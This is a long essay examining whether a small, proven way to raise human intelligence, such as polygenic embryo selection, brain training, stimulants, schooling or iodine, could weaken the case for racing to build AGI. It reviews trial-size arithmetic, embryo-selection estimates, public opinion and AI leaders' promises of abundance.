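# Could a modest way to raise human intelligence slow the race to build AGI?

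## The argument and where it comes from

Some people who want AI development to slow down think a proven way to make people slightly smarter would help, even if the smarter people did nothing in particular. AI companies promise cures, scientific breakthroughs and abundance. If the method visibly worked, people could answer that humanity can get those things with its own intelligence. The case for building very powerful AI as fast as possible would then look weaker, and fewer people would want to work on it, fund it or allow it.

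Tsvi Benson-Tilsen stated this idea in two sentences of a 2026 FAQ on the forum LessWrong. *New cause area*, which he posted on another forum as TsviBT (2026), describes his roughly ten years of research on AI safety, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. He came to think the problem was extremely hard and nowhere near being solved in time, and he now works on raising human intelligence instead.

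### The terms

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) is any method of making living people smarter, or future people smarter than they would otherwise have been. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems limited by thinking rather than by money or stamina. This includes judgement, creativity and political charisma as well as mathematics. In practice he narrows it to IQ, because a trait that is hard to measure is also hard to raise. IQ scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points, where SD is the usual unit of spread in a trait.

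Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. In his *FAQ* on reprogenetics and AGI timelines (2026), Benson-Tilsen uses the term more strictly, for a system that combines fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to work out new things rather than reuse what others have worked out, with a machine's advantages for improving itself. He thinks that such a system would probably take over the world soon after its creation, and that nobody has built one yet.

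Capabilities research makes AI systems more able. Benson-Tilsen splits it loosely into "Red" research, large training runs on ideas that have already shown promise, and "Blue" research, open-ended theory that a few people can do on ordinary computers. The split matters for slowing AI down because a regulator can find a large datacentre far more easily than a theorist. Benson-Tilsen wants capabilities research to slow because he assumes that a real AGI would kill everyone unless someone had first solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Someone who rejects that assumption can still ask whether a visible HIA method would slow capabilities research.

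The LessWrong FAQ sorts HIA methods by the size of their effect. A weak method adds less than 1 SD of intelligence, a medium method adds 1 to 2.5 SDs, and a strong method adds more than 2.5, though Benson-Tilsen calls these cut-offs arbitrary. A weak method would leave an average person just below an IQ of 115 at most, a level about one person in six reaches anyway. A strong method would take the same person above 137, a level about one in 160 reaches. He uses the labels inconsistently across texts, so the numbers are a safer guide. *HIA and X-risk part 2* illustrates a strong method with a gain of 30 or 50 points, but 30 points is only a medium gain by the FAQ's cut-offs. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), the goal is many people 7 SDs above the mean, a level he puts at one person in a trillion.

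He also warns, at the top of the LessWrong FAQ, that its notion of a weak method is muddled, and that some of his arguments may be circular or contradictory depending on how readers interpret the term. In some passages, a weak method is one with a small effect. In others, it is a research plan with no good theory of how to reach large effects, or no good reason to expect any gain in general intelligence. Only the small-effect meaning fits the claim about slowing AI, which requires a method that works and is legible, meaning that its effect can convince people outside the field.

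### Two sentences in a list of caveats

In most of the LessWrong FAQ, Benson-Tilsen argues for pursuing large gains in intelligence directly, in reply to people who ask why he does not start with small gains, which should be easier. He argues that the value of extra intelligence rises steeply towards the top of the range, and that a method that truly raises general intelligence a little is not much easier to find than one that raises it a lot. He thinks the hard part is knowing what raises general intelligence at all, and that anyone who works this out can probably get larger gains from the same method. He counts even a good night's sleep as a weak method, but the example that supports his point is polygenic embryo selection, which he regards as an early version of a strong method. Parents using IVF choose among their embryos with a score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants.

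The claim about AI comes later, among the caveats. Benson-Tilsen notes that some of his reasoning assumes an HIA technology's main benefit comes from what its recipients go on to contribute. He gives two examples of how a weak method might do good in other ways. If it worked and was legible, it could attract much more interest in HIA and so bring strong methods sooner. It could also slow capabilities research indirectly, by offering "a tangible hopeful alternative to AGI".

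He counts both effects as benefits, which is consistent with his belief that strong HIA is among the best ways to reduce the danger from AGI. Someone who expects much smarter people to speed up AI would see the first effect as working against the second. In the caveat, he does not address that possibility or estimate the size of either effect.

His other writings differ on how large the effect would be. In the comments under *New cause area*, in March 2026, a reader objected that a child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher, too late if AGI arrives within 15. TsviBT largely agreed, but replied that the reader had overlooked an important effect of HIA, which is to show that nobody needs "to risk everything on AGI". In the reprogenetics *FAQ*, he considers how large an effect a credible plan for HIA would have on the motive for building AGI, and guesses "Presumably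 not very large". He supposes that many people in the field want money, power or status and would find another justification, but adds that he cannot put a firm bound on the effect in either direction. The guess deserves more weight than the reply, since he made it while considering the effect on its own and gave a reason for it.

The idea goes back at least to November 2025 in Benson-Tilsen's work. His *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) contained the argument that abundance from human brainpower would leave people with less motive to build AGI and fewer public arguments for it. In that version, millions of geniuses are already curing diseases. The argument in the LessWrong FAQ assumes a much weaker method, which would deliver little abundance for a long time, if ever, so people would have to respond to the prospect of abundance.

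### Older versions of the idea

The idea that human enhancement and AI are alternatives is much older. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed several ways that minds greater than human might appear. Machines might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, but so might large computer networks together with their users, people working through very close interfaces with computers, or people improved through biology. He called the paths that build on people intelligence amplification (IA) and took most of his examples from computing, including human-machine teams at chess tournaments, better tools for group work, and the internet. He thought IA was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because nature had already solved the hardest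 problems in building a human mind.

Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was an easier route than AI, but he did not expect it to draw anyone away from AI. He wrote that he was not proposing to cut funding for AI research, and he expected progress in each field to help the other. He also thought that attempts to hold AI back would fail, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He had hoped to find IA clearly safer, but in the end he was sure only that it was worth considering and might widen the options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

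By 2011, people on LessWrong were asking whether to enhance human intelligence or build AI first. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011) argued for enhancing people first. Dai reasoned that humans seem barely smart enough to build a dangerous superintelligence, so it would be surprising if they were also smart enough to build a safe one. Dai thought it better to invest in cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, and to try to delay all significant AI work until they grew up. Dai treated the delay as a separate task and did not suggest that enhancement would cause it.

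Dai also quoted the opposite view from an earlier essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans built a "Friendly AI", the older name for an aligned one, before anyone else could. He added that anyone who wanted that outcome would have to speed up enhancement, because he would be hard to persuade to slow down. In reply, Dai worried that work on Friendly AI would divert resources from amplification, the reverse of the 2026 claim.

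The closest precedent for the present claim came from a commenter under Dai's post, who asked why anyone wanted a superintelligence in the first place. If the aim was to cure ageing, end scarcity and settle space, the commenter suggested, a group of amplified humans with IQs of around 250 might be enough, at least for a while. Solving those problems without AGI would let people take their time over developing it. Another participant doubted that people could count on steady progress in so many fields. Both were discussing what very smart people could accomplish, whereas the present claim concerns how a small, well-proven gain in intelligence would affect other people's enthusiasm for AI.

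A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety*, framed the issue as a race, arguing that the alignment problem never arises if biological superintelligence comes before AGI. In his 2024 survey of methods, Benson-Tilsen dismissed nootropic drugs, brain training and good sleep as "weaksauce", and the only weak measure he prioritized was getting rid of lead poisoning. In 2026, a commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* complained about how late "a proper AI-first vs IA-first debate" had come.

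### The version on the book site

Yudkowsky has since changed his emphasis. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a halt to the race towards superhuman AI. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the book's website for biotech researchers, funders and policymakers, describes human enhancement as one of the most hopeful strategies available, mainly because smarter people might solve alignment. It also makes a claim similar to Benson-Tilsen's, that with many more very smart people, science and medicine would advance quickly and there would be "much less justification for rushing to make superhuman AI".

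This claim is about strong methods. On the page, "modest improvements" means one or two steps beyond Einstein, which is far more than a gain of a few IQ points for ordinary people.

The site also puts the steps in a different order. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is not a plan that can run alongside AI development. They want governments to shut down the race first, which would give the enhanced researchers years or decades to work. Another page, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, calls augmentation "no substitute" for halting AI research. In Benson-Tilsen's caveat, by contrast, a first success in enhancement helps bring about the slowdown. The two positions are compatible, but the book's case for enhancement does not support the caveat.

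### What would have to happen

For a weak method to slow AI in the way Benson-Tilsen suggests, events have to follow one another roughly like this:

1. Someone develops a method that adds a little general intelligence, and it works.
2. People outside the field believe that it works.
3. They come to see it as a visible alternative, another way to get the benefits promised from AGI, and the case for building AGI weakens in their eyes.
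4. Some of them act on this. Researchers and investors move from capabilities research to HIA, a shift known here as displacement, or voters and politicians give more support to a pause, meaning an enforced halt or slowdown in the development of more capable AI.
5. AI progress becomes slower than it would have been without the method.

The argument works only if every step holds. It stops at the second step if the method convinces only geneticists, and at the fourth if the people who change their minds have no influence over AI.

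The fourth step offers two ways forward, displacement and a pause. Displacement requires the people who now build or fund AI to change their minds, though they have the most to lose by doing so, while a pause needs support from a much wider public, most of whom would give up nothing. Benson-Tilsen gives a reason why HIA might matter to that wider public. In the reprogenetics *FAQ*, he asks, "We pause, and then what?" and answers that a pause is worth most if people use the time to become better able to handle AGI. A method that already worked a little would make that answer easier to believe.

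The word "slower" in the last step needs some care. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes a change in the date of a landmark from a change in its timing relative to other landmarks. If AGI arrived in the same year but alignment research had progressed further by then, he would count that as a gain, even though nothing had slowed down. The caveat in the LessWrong FAQ is about the pace of capabilities research itself.

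The same weak method could have other results. It might mainly bring forward stronger enhancement, the other effect that Benson-Tilsen names. It might speed up AI research, a danger that takes up much of his *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Or the companies and governments racing to build AGI might ignore it. Faster enhancement and faster AI research could easily happen together, and either could follow a real but brief slowdown.

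## What a working and visible weak method would look like

The chain begins with a method that works and that people outside the field believe works. Benson-Tilsen adds that it must reach many people, because a slight gain would matter across millions of people but change little across a few hundred. Scale also matters to the argument about AI, because a treatment that only rich families can buy is a poor answer to a company that promises cures for everyone.

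To work, a method has to raise general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common g. A method that raises g should help with many kinds of problem, including kinds the person has never practised. Benson-Tilsen complains that most proposed weak methods improve something narrower, such as alertness, focus or the need for sleep. He doubts that such gains let anyone grasp more complex ideas or learn three times as fast, as some people already do compared with others.

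### Proving a small gain

IQ tests are the obvious way to measure a gain in intelligence, but they mislead most when the gain is small. People usually score higher the second time they take a test. Hausknecht and colleagues (2007) pooled 50 studies of people retaking ability tests and found an average improvement of 0.26 SD, or about 4 IQ points, which is as much as many weak methods might add at best. Expecting to improve can also raise scores. Foroughi and colleagues (2016) recruited one group of volunteers with a flyer promising that brain training would make them smarter, and another with a neutral flyer. Both groups did the same hour of training, but only the first group's scores rose, by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points.

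A person can also get better at the type of puzzle on the test without improving at anything else. When amateurs experiment on themselves and pool their results, Benson-Tilsen expects some to cheat, either for attention or because they are fooling themselves. He suspects the resulting noise has cancelled much of the benefit of these experiments, which are otherwise very easy to run.

A convincing trial would therefore assign people at random, give the comparison group something equally plausible to do or take, use several kinds of test that nobody had practised, and test everyone again months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, it would also need about 15.7/d² people in each arm, where d is the effect in SDs. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the threshold for significance, 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80%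 power, and the 2 accounts for noise from both arms.

Detecting an effect of 0.5 SD, or 7.5 IQ points, takes 63 people per arm of a trial. An effect of 0.3 SD takes 174, and 0.2 SD, or 3 points, takes 392. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. A crude test also raises the number, because random error in the scores makes the effect harder to detect. The 13-question reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health database, has a reliability of about 0.61, so using it to detect a 0.3 SD effect would take about 287 people per arm instead of 174.

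These numbers are ordinary for drug trials, and a moderately rich funder could pay for a study this large. Most research on making people smarter has used far smaller groups, often with weak controls, so the field has a history of exciting results that later shrank.

### A claim that faded

Dual n-back training is the best-known case. The trainee watches squares appear at different places on a screen while hearing a stream of letters, and has to spot when either one matches what came *n* steps earlier. As the trainee improves, *n* goes up. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi et al., 2008) reported that young adults who did this for 8 to 19 days improved on a reasoning test they had not trained for, and that those who trained longer improved more. The study had 70 participants, and the half who did not train were given no other activity instead.

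If the result had held up, a free computer exercise could raise adults' fluid intelligence within a month, which is close to what Benson-Tilsen's argument requires. Redick and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with a comparison group that practised a different demanding task. Both groups got better at the task they practised, but neither improved on the tests of reasoning and other abilities.

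The dispute then moved to meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Au and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of n-back training and found a gain of about 0.24 SD, or 3 to 4 IQ points. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons from working-memory training in general and found no convincing gain in reasoning when the comparison group had also been given something to do. Eight years after the first paper, specialists still disagreed about whether the method did anything for intelligence. Even if the small gain was real, outsiders had no good way to tell.

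### Embryo selection in numbers

Polygenic embryo selection has better evidence behind it than any brain exercise. The score gives each variant a weight taken from large genetic studies of people's test results. If the parents transfer the embryo with the highest score, the average benefit, compared with picking one at random, is roughly:

expected gain in IQ points = E[best of n] × √(r²/2) × 15

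E[best of n] is how far above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve falls on average, in SDs. It is 1.163 for five embryos and 1.539 for ten. r² is the share of IQ variance that the score explains among unrelated people. The formula halves r² because siblings get their genes from the same two parents and so differ less than strangers do. The 15 converts SDs into IQ points.

Choosing the best-scoring of five embryos gives about 2.8 IQ points if the score explains 5% of the variance in IQ, and about 4.9 if it explains 16%. Having more embryos to choose from helps little. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* that choosing among 1,000 embryos would yield only about 1.7 times the gain from choosing among ten.

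Their paper is the usual source for the claim that embryo selection adds 2.5 IQ points. They took the DNA of 919 young Greek men whose cognitive ability other researchers had tested, paired the genomes at random into 500 imaginary couples, and simulated each couple's embryos. Their genetic score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. The best of ten embryos came out about 3 points above its siblings' average, and the best of five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, about 2.5. They forecast that a score that explained four times as much of the variance would double the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points.

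Something close to that quadrupling has since happened. Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, tested its own score in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. Among people in UK Biobank, the score explained 16.4% of the variance in the short reasoning test. The company also tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings, which is more telling because a score can predict well among unrelated people partly by reflecting whether they grew up in better-off or better-educated homes. That is useless for choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same home. Between siblings, a score 1 SD higher went with a test result 0.355 SD higher, compared with 0.406 SD among unrelated people, so the score kept most of its predictive power. After adding 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 and 10 and correcting for the imprecision of the tests, the company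 estimated the link with underlying ability at 0.448.

A geneticist's essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, makes the case against. It uses an estimate that common genetic variants can explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families, and concludes that even a perfect score based on those variants would add about 6 points with ten embryos. The table applies the same formula to these figures, replacing r with the sibling results where Herasight measured them. The last column applies the trial-size rule to the gain from five embryos.

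| Accuracy of the score | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 | Children per arm to detect the best-of-5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains 5% of IQ variance | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 464 |
| Explains 16% of IQ variance | 4.9 | 6.5 | 145 |
| Herasight's sibling result, on the tests as given | 4.4 | 5.8 | 184 |
| Herasight's sibling result, corrected for test error | 5.5 | 7.3 | 116 |
| The critic's ceiling of 14% within families | 4.6 | 6.1 | 166 |

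Herasight and its critic disagree less than their language suggests. Before the correction for test error, Herasight's result implies a gain of 5.8 points from ten embryos, just under the critic's ceiling of 6.1. They disagree about whether to make that correction and whether 6 points are worth having. The correction seems reasonable for a trait as hard to measure as intelligence. *Embryo selection*, an older online cost-benefit analysis, is consistent with these figures. It used the scores available in 2016 and estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos, with an upper limit of 9 for scores of this kind.

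So a gain of 4 to 7 points is a fair estimate for a couple with five to ten usable embryos, and many couples have fewer. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a plain-language companion to the 2019 study, lists several things that shrink the gain in practice: older women produce fewer embryos, some embryos never lead to a birth, and parents who also select for health give up part of the gain in IQ. A couple with only two embryos would gain less than 3 points, even by Herasight's corrected figure. The scores also predict less accurately for people without European ancestry. In the African American part of the American sample, Herasight's score kept 64% of its predictive strength.

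That makes embryo selection a weak method that probably works. Benson-Tilsen similarly thinks no current method realistically adds 0.5 SD on average, though embryo selection comes close and can reach 0.5 SD for some couples.

### What an outsider can see

Parents who select an embryo cannot see the gain in their own child, because they have no way to compare that child with the one they would otherwise have had. Testing the child would not settle it either. According to the critic's essay, one person's score differs by 8 points on average between two tests taken a month apart, which is more than the whole expected benefit. Karavani and colleagues considered a generous case, with ten embryos and a much better genetic score than the one they had. The selected child of average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, but the likely range would run from 88 to 125, and about one such child in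 four would still score below the population average. They also looked at real families with about ten grown children each. The child with the top genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, though the genetic score for height was far more accurate than the one for IQ.

The gain exists only as an average over many families, so the public has to rely on specialists or companies to report it. The sibling studies are good evidence, since chance decides which of their parents' genes each sibling gets. But none of those siblings were born through selection, and following the reasoning takes some statistics. A direct comparison of selected and unselected children would be easier to understand. It would need only a few hundred children, according to the table, but researchers would have to wait years until the children were old enough to test.

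For now, specialists disagree in public. Herasight does not disclose how it calculates its score, so other scientists cannot check the headline figure by rebuilding the score. All three journal reviewers at first asked for the full details. The company declined, and one reviewer strongly recommended rejection unless it provided them, but the journal published the paper anyway. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, told the magazine Mother Jones (2026) that selecting embryos "to get smart kids is pretty impossible". Herasight's communications director, Jonathan Anomaly, told the magazine that looking at an embryo's predicted IQ by itself is "borderline nonsense", and that parents should look at serious health risks first.

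Advertising has probably made the problem worse. Nucleus Genomics, another company in the field, has run posters in the New York subway urging people to "Have your best baby". Its model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos (Radar Digital, *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, November 2026). If that is the gap between the lowest and highest embryos, choosing the highest would gain only half as much over a random pick, about 7 points, but a reader could easily mistake 14.3 points for the benefit. In September 2026 the US advertising watchdog, the NAD, found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). Nucleus plans to appeal. According to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo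 screening into clinical care*, professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use at all.

The evidence suggests that the whole thing is not just hype, but someone who follows the news could reasonably conclude that it is. That matters because the argument about AI depends on what people believe.

### Price, uptake and acceptance

Mother Jones reports that Nucleus charges a few thousand dollars on top of the price of IVF. That is a modest addition for parents already going through IVF, but anyone else would have to pay for IVF too. Live Science (2026) reports that IVF costs tens of thousands of dollars a cycle in the United States and that Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover it. IVF is also physically hard on the woman, and few fertile couples will go through it for 5 IQ points.

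Patients already have their embryos tested for extra chromosomes or single-gene disorders in 44% of IVF cycles, so adding a polygenic score is a small step for the clinic. But Live Science could name only two companies that test for intelligence, Nucleus and Herasight. A third well-known company, Orchid, sells polygenic screening for disease but not for IQ. Benson-Tilsen thinks reduced disease risk is probably the main reason polygenic selection has spread as far as it has, and that the intelligence benefit has contributed less because it is harder to show.

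IVF accounts for roughly one US birth in forty. If all those families selected for IQ and gained 5 points, the birth cohort's average would rise by about an eighth of a point. The number of exceptionally able people would rise more, proportionally, because a small shift in a bell curve changes its far end most. Benson-Tilsen calculates that if a random 10% of people gained 0.5 SD, the number with an IQ of 160 or more would rise by about 60%. But a method that added 3 SDs would raise that number about fiftyfold with a tenth as many users. He estimates very roughly that a weak method needs 100 times as many users as a strong one to have the same effect on the number of people at the far end.

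Public opinion is less of an obstacle than one might expect, though people's answers depend heavily on the question. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* describes a 2024 survey in which nearly three-quarters of US adults supported screening embryos for disease risk, but only about a third approved of using screening to predict traits unrelated to disease. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reported another survey in which 58% had no moral objection to selecting embryos for medical or non-medical traits.

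The most informative study, published in August 2026 and described in the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos*, separated what people want to know from what they do once they know it. Of 735 Americans asked whether they would test embryos, 65% said they would test for low IQ and 79% for heart disease. Another 732 had to choose between pairs of embryos after seeing genetic information about them. A raised chance of heart disease reduced the likelihood of picking an embryo by 40 percentage points, and a raised chance of low IQ reduced it by 32. A sample of 623 adults in China responded similarly.

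These choices were hypothetical, and the researchers point out that their scenarios made the predictions look much more accurate than they are. They also asked about avoiding low IQ, whereas earlier surveys asked about selecting for high IQ, which may explain much of the apparent rise in support. A public that accepts embryo selection as protection against disadvantage has not yet accepted it as a way to make humanity smarter, and only that second use competes with the promises of AI companies.

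### Drugs, currents and supplements

A treatment for adults would be easier to test and sell, and recipients could judge it within weeks. Stimulants are the first candidates that come to mind because many students and professionals already take them. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of single doses in healthy adults. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improved performance on mental tasks by 0.12 SD on average and methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, by 0.21 SD, while d-amphetamine had no reliable effect. The tasks mostly measured memory, attention and self-control, so these small gains may have little to do with g. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 volunteers hard puzzles about packing a knapsack with the most valuable items. The volunteers worked harder and longer on stimulants but chose their moves less well.

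Stimulants therefore meet the condition of scale but not the first condition. Their effects also do not accumulate, because past a certain point, taking more makes people think worse.

Brain stimulation has weaker evidence and few users. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) reviewed studies of a single session of weak direct current through the scalp and found no reliable effect on thinking in healthy people. Grover and colleagues (2023) found that alternating current improved several mental abilities by small to moderate amounts across 102 studies. Those studies had about 2,900 participants in total, an average of fewer than 30 each, which is far too few to meet the trial-size rule. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that magnetic stimulation might lift someone out of an unhelpful mental state but would not raise the limit of what they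 can work out on a good day.

Creatine, a cheap supplement popular with weightlifters, once looked promising. Rae and colleagues (2003) gave it to 45 young vegetarians, who get little creatine from food, and reported a large improvement in reasoning and memory after six weeks. Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) ran a larger trial of the same daily dose with 123 people, including vegetarians and meat-eaters. They found no statistically significant effect on either ability, but their results allow for a gain of one or two IQ points. If a gain of that size is real, creatine would be very good value, but the benefit would be almost impossible for anyone to notice. A trial would need 1,570 people per arm to detect a gain of 1.5 points.

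### School, lead and iodine

The methods with the best evidence, such as schooling, are old and unexciting. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and concluded that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by roughly 1 to 5 points. Some of their evidence came from countries that raised the school-leaving age, which forced some pupils to stay on for reasons unrelated to their ability. Each extra year of schooling due to those reforms added about 2 points.

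Education clearly operates at scale, and everyone has heard of it, but it is less certain whether it raises general intelligence (g). Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) followed about 1,100 Scots tested at age 11 and again at around 70, and found that schooling seemed to improve particular skills directly, with no sign of a gain in g. Education is also slow and expensive. Rich countries already provide a great deal of it, and hardly anyone would see another year of school as a new way to cure cancer.

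Lead does lasting damage to children's brains. Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled data on 1,333 children and found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with an IQ about 4 points lower. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood exposure, much of it from leaded petrol, had lowered the IQ of the average American alive in 2015 by about 2.6 points. Iodine deficiency in pregnancy and infancy can do even more harm. The United States began adding iodine to salt in 1924, and Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017) estimated that this raised IQ by around 15 points among the quarter of the population who had been most deficient.

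Iodised salt comes nearest to meeting all three conditions. It works, health authorities everywhere accept that it does, and most of the world's households use it at almost no cost. But it only repairs a deficiency, so someone with enough iodine gains nothing from more, just as, in Benson-Tilsen's words, "you can't remove lead twice". And few people who buy the salt think of it as a way to make humanity smarter, so even a proven and nearly universal method can fail to become a visible alternative.

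### Could a determined search find one?

No current method meets all three conditions for healthy people. Embryo selection probably raises general intelligence, but outsiders cannot easily see that it does, and few families can use it. Many people take stimulants, but these do not raise general intelligence. School has a well-documented effect on test scores, but it is not a new method.

Benson-Tilsen thinks there are reasons for this. A weak effect is hard to tell from noise, especially if it varies between people and takes months to appear. A minor inconvenience is also enough to put people off when the gain is small. Sleep is free, yet a quarter or more of American adults sleep badly, and he doubts that many would find time for 40 minutes of brain stimulation a day. He also finds that people who look for weak methods tend to give up when the first attempts disappoint. In his reading of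 the history, most of the exciting claims were false, and the methods that did work went largely unused, apart from caffeine, nicotine and a few others.

He says he is unsure of this conclusion, which rests on only the proposals he has seen. He suspects that moderate effort could still uncover some weak methods, and says that a new one that was scalable and could be made legible would nearly refute his argument. He thinks the next step would be a determined, well-organised and publicly documented search. He mentions one theory that would explain why earlier searches failed. If g depends on many separate features of the brain, each treatment might help only very slightly, and the gains might add up only when the treatments act on different features.

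By the trial-size rule, a treatment worth 0.1 SD takes 1,570 people per arm to detect, so a researcher who tested five such treatments one at a time, in groups of 40, would almost certainly dismiss all five. If their effects simply added, the combination would be worth 0.5 SD, and a trial of it would need only 63 people per arm. There is hardly any evidence that such a combination exists, since the effects of similar treatments tend to stop adding up, and many treatments only help people who start out impaired. But it would be cheap to look for one, and a positive result, repeated by a laboratory with no financial stake in it, would be far easier for outsiders to believe than a genetic score.

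## Whether it would weaken the case for building AGI

A successful trial would show that a method works, but people might still not see it as a substitute for AGI. Whether they do depends on an argument about abundance, which Benson-Tilsen sets out most fully in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. The argument is that human ingenuity has already given people medicine, cheap food, fast transport, films and software. AGI would be more ingenious than any human, so it should supply more, including cures for disease, longer lives and cheap housing. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is the main argument people give for building AGI, but he rejects it because he expects AGI to kill everyone, leaving no one to benefit.

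But the argument depends on ingenuity, whether it comes from a machine or a person. If millions of very clever people were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, AGI would have less to add, and the risk of building it would be harder to justify. Benson-Tilsen expects some people to want AGI less as a result. Others would want it just as much for their own reasons, but would find it harder to defend publicly by pointing to cures.

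As a rough illustration, suppose a future with safe AGI is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a future without AGI is worth 50. Someone who goes by expected value should then favour building AGI as long as the risk of extinction is below 50%. The highest tolerable risk is 1 − N/100, where N is the value of the future without AGI. If strong HIA were certain and raised N to 80, the highest tolerable risk would be only 20%. A weak method could not raise N that much by itself, but if it convinced people that strong HIA was 10 percentage points likelier than they had thought, N would rise by 3, to 53, and the highest tolerable risk would fall to 47%.

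The values are invented and hardly anyone decides this way, but the calculation suggests who might change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would still favour AGI, and someone who puts it at 90% already opposes it. That leaves the few people whose estimates are near the break-even point, and the much larger number who have never weighed the options and might respond to a general sense that humanity has another way to prosper.

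### What AI leaders say AGI is for

The people who run the leading AI companies promise abundance. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that it would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. By then, he thinks, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

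Amodei made a similar promise on a World Economic Forum podcast, where he said AI would help cure cancer but also carried "immense and grave risks". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, foresees "radical abundance" and a new golden era of discovery (Lichtenberg, 2026, in Fortune). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that people can now imagine a world where all diseases have cures. He adds in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that both will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

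Amodei's reasoning also suggests that smarter people, not just AI, could deliver some of this. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks the rate could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented and creative researchers. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

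But human researchers could not match the speed he promises, which depends on running millions of fast copies of the same system. He does say that people and machines would both be held back, because cells grow at their own pace, many experiments have to be done in sequence, and clinical trials take time. Those limits narrow AI's advantage in medicine and are one reason he doubts that even AI could deliver a century of progress in a year.

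Other promised benefits of AGI depend little on exceptional intelligence. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) give OpenAI's three main goals as an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Their everyday examples include making sense of a medical bill, starting a small business and caring for an ageing parent. A slightly cleverer generation of scientists would not give anyone a personal assistant. Altman also expects the cost of intelligence to fall to nearly the cost of electricity, and no way of improving people could make skilled work that cheap.

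The abundance argument describes the companies' public case fairly well, but HIA could replace only the part that depends on new discoveries. That part includes cures, which probably have the widest appeal.

### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

Critics put the main objections to Benson-Tilsen in March 2026, in the comments on his Effective Altruism Forum post. When he told one reader that human intelligence amplification would show that nobody needs to risk everything on AGI, the reader replied that society would probably still not give up AGI if it could arrive first. Benson-Tilsen said he was quite uncertain about this. He wanted to know why people are really pursuing AGI and what would make researchers stop, but he had no time to find out and urged someone else to do so.

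Another commenter thought the supposed benefit of HIA was not real. On this view, people are building AGI because they think they can, not because they fear a shortage of clever humans. They also expect, rightly or wrongly, that AGI will be cheaper than the smartest possible humans, easier to control, better at solving problems and available much sooner. Some even expect AGI to provide a way to make people genetically smarter, which would make HIA one of the benefits of AGI.

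Much of this fits what the companies' leaders say. In February 2026 Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away (Fortune, 2026). No child born through embryo selection will be doing research by then. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), mentions raising human intelligence as something AI-driven biology might make possible. The commenter's point about control is weaker, since Amodei himself writes that there is ample evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control.

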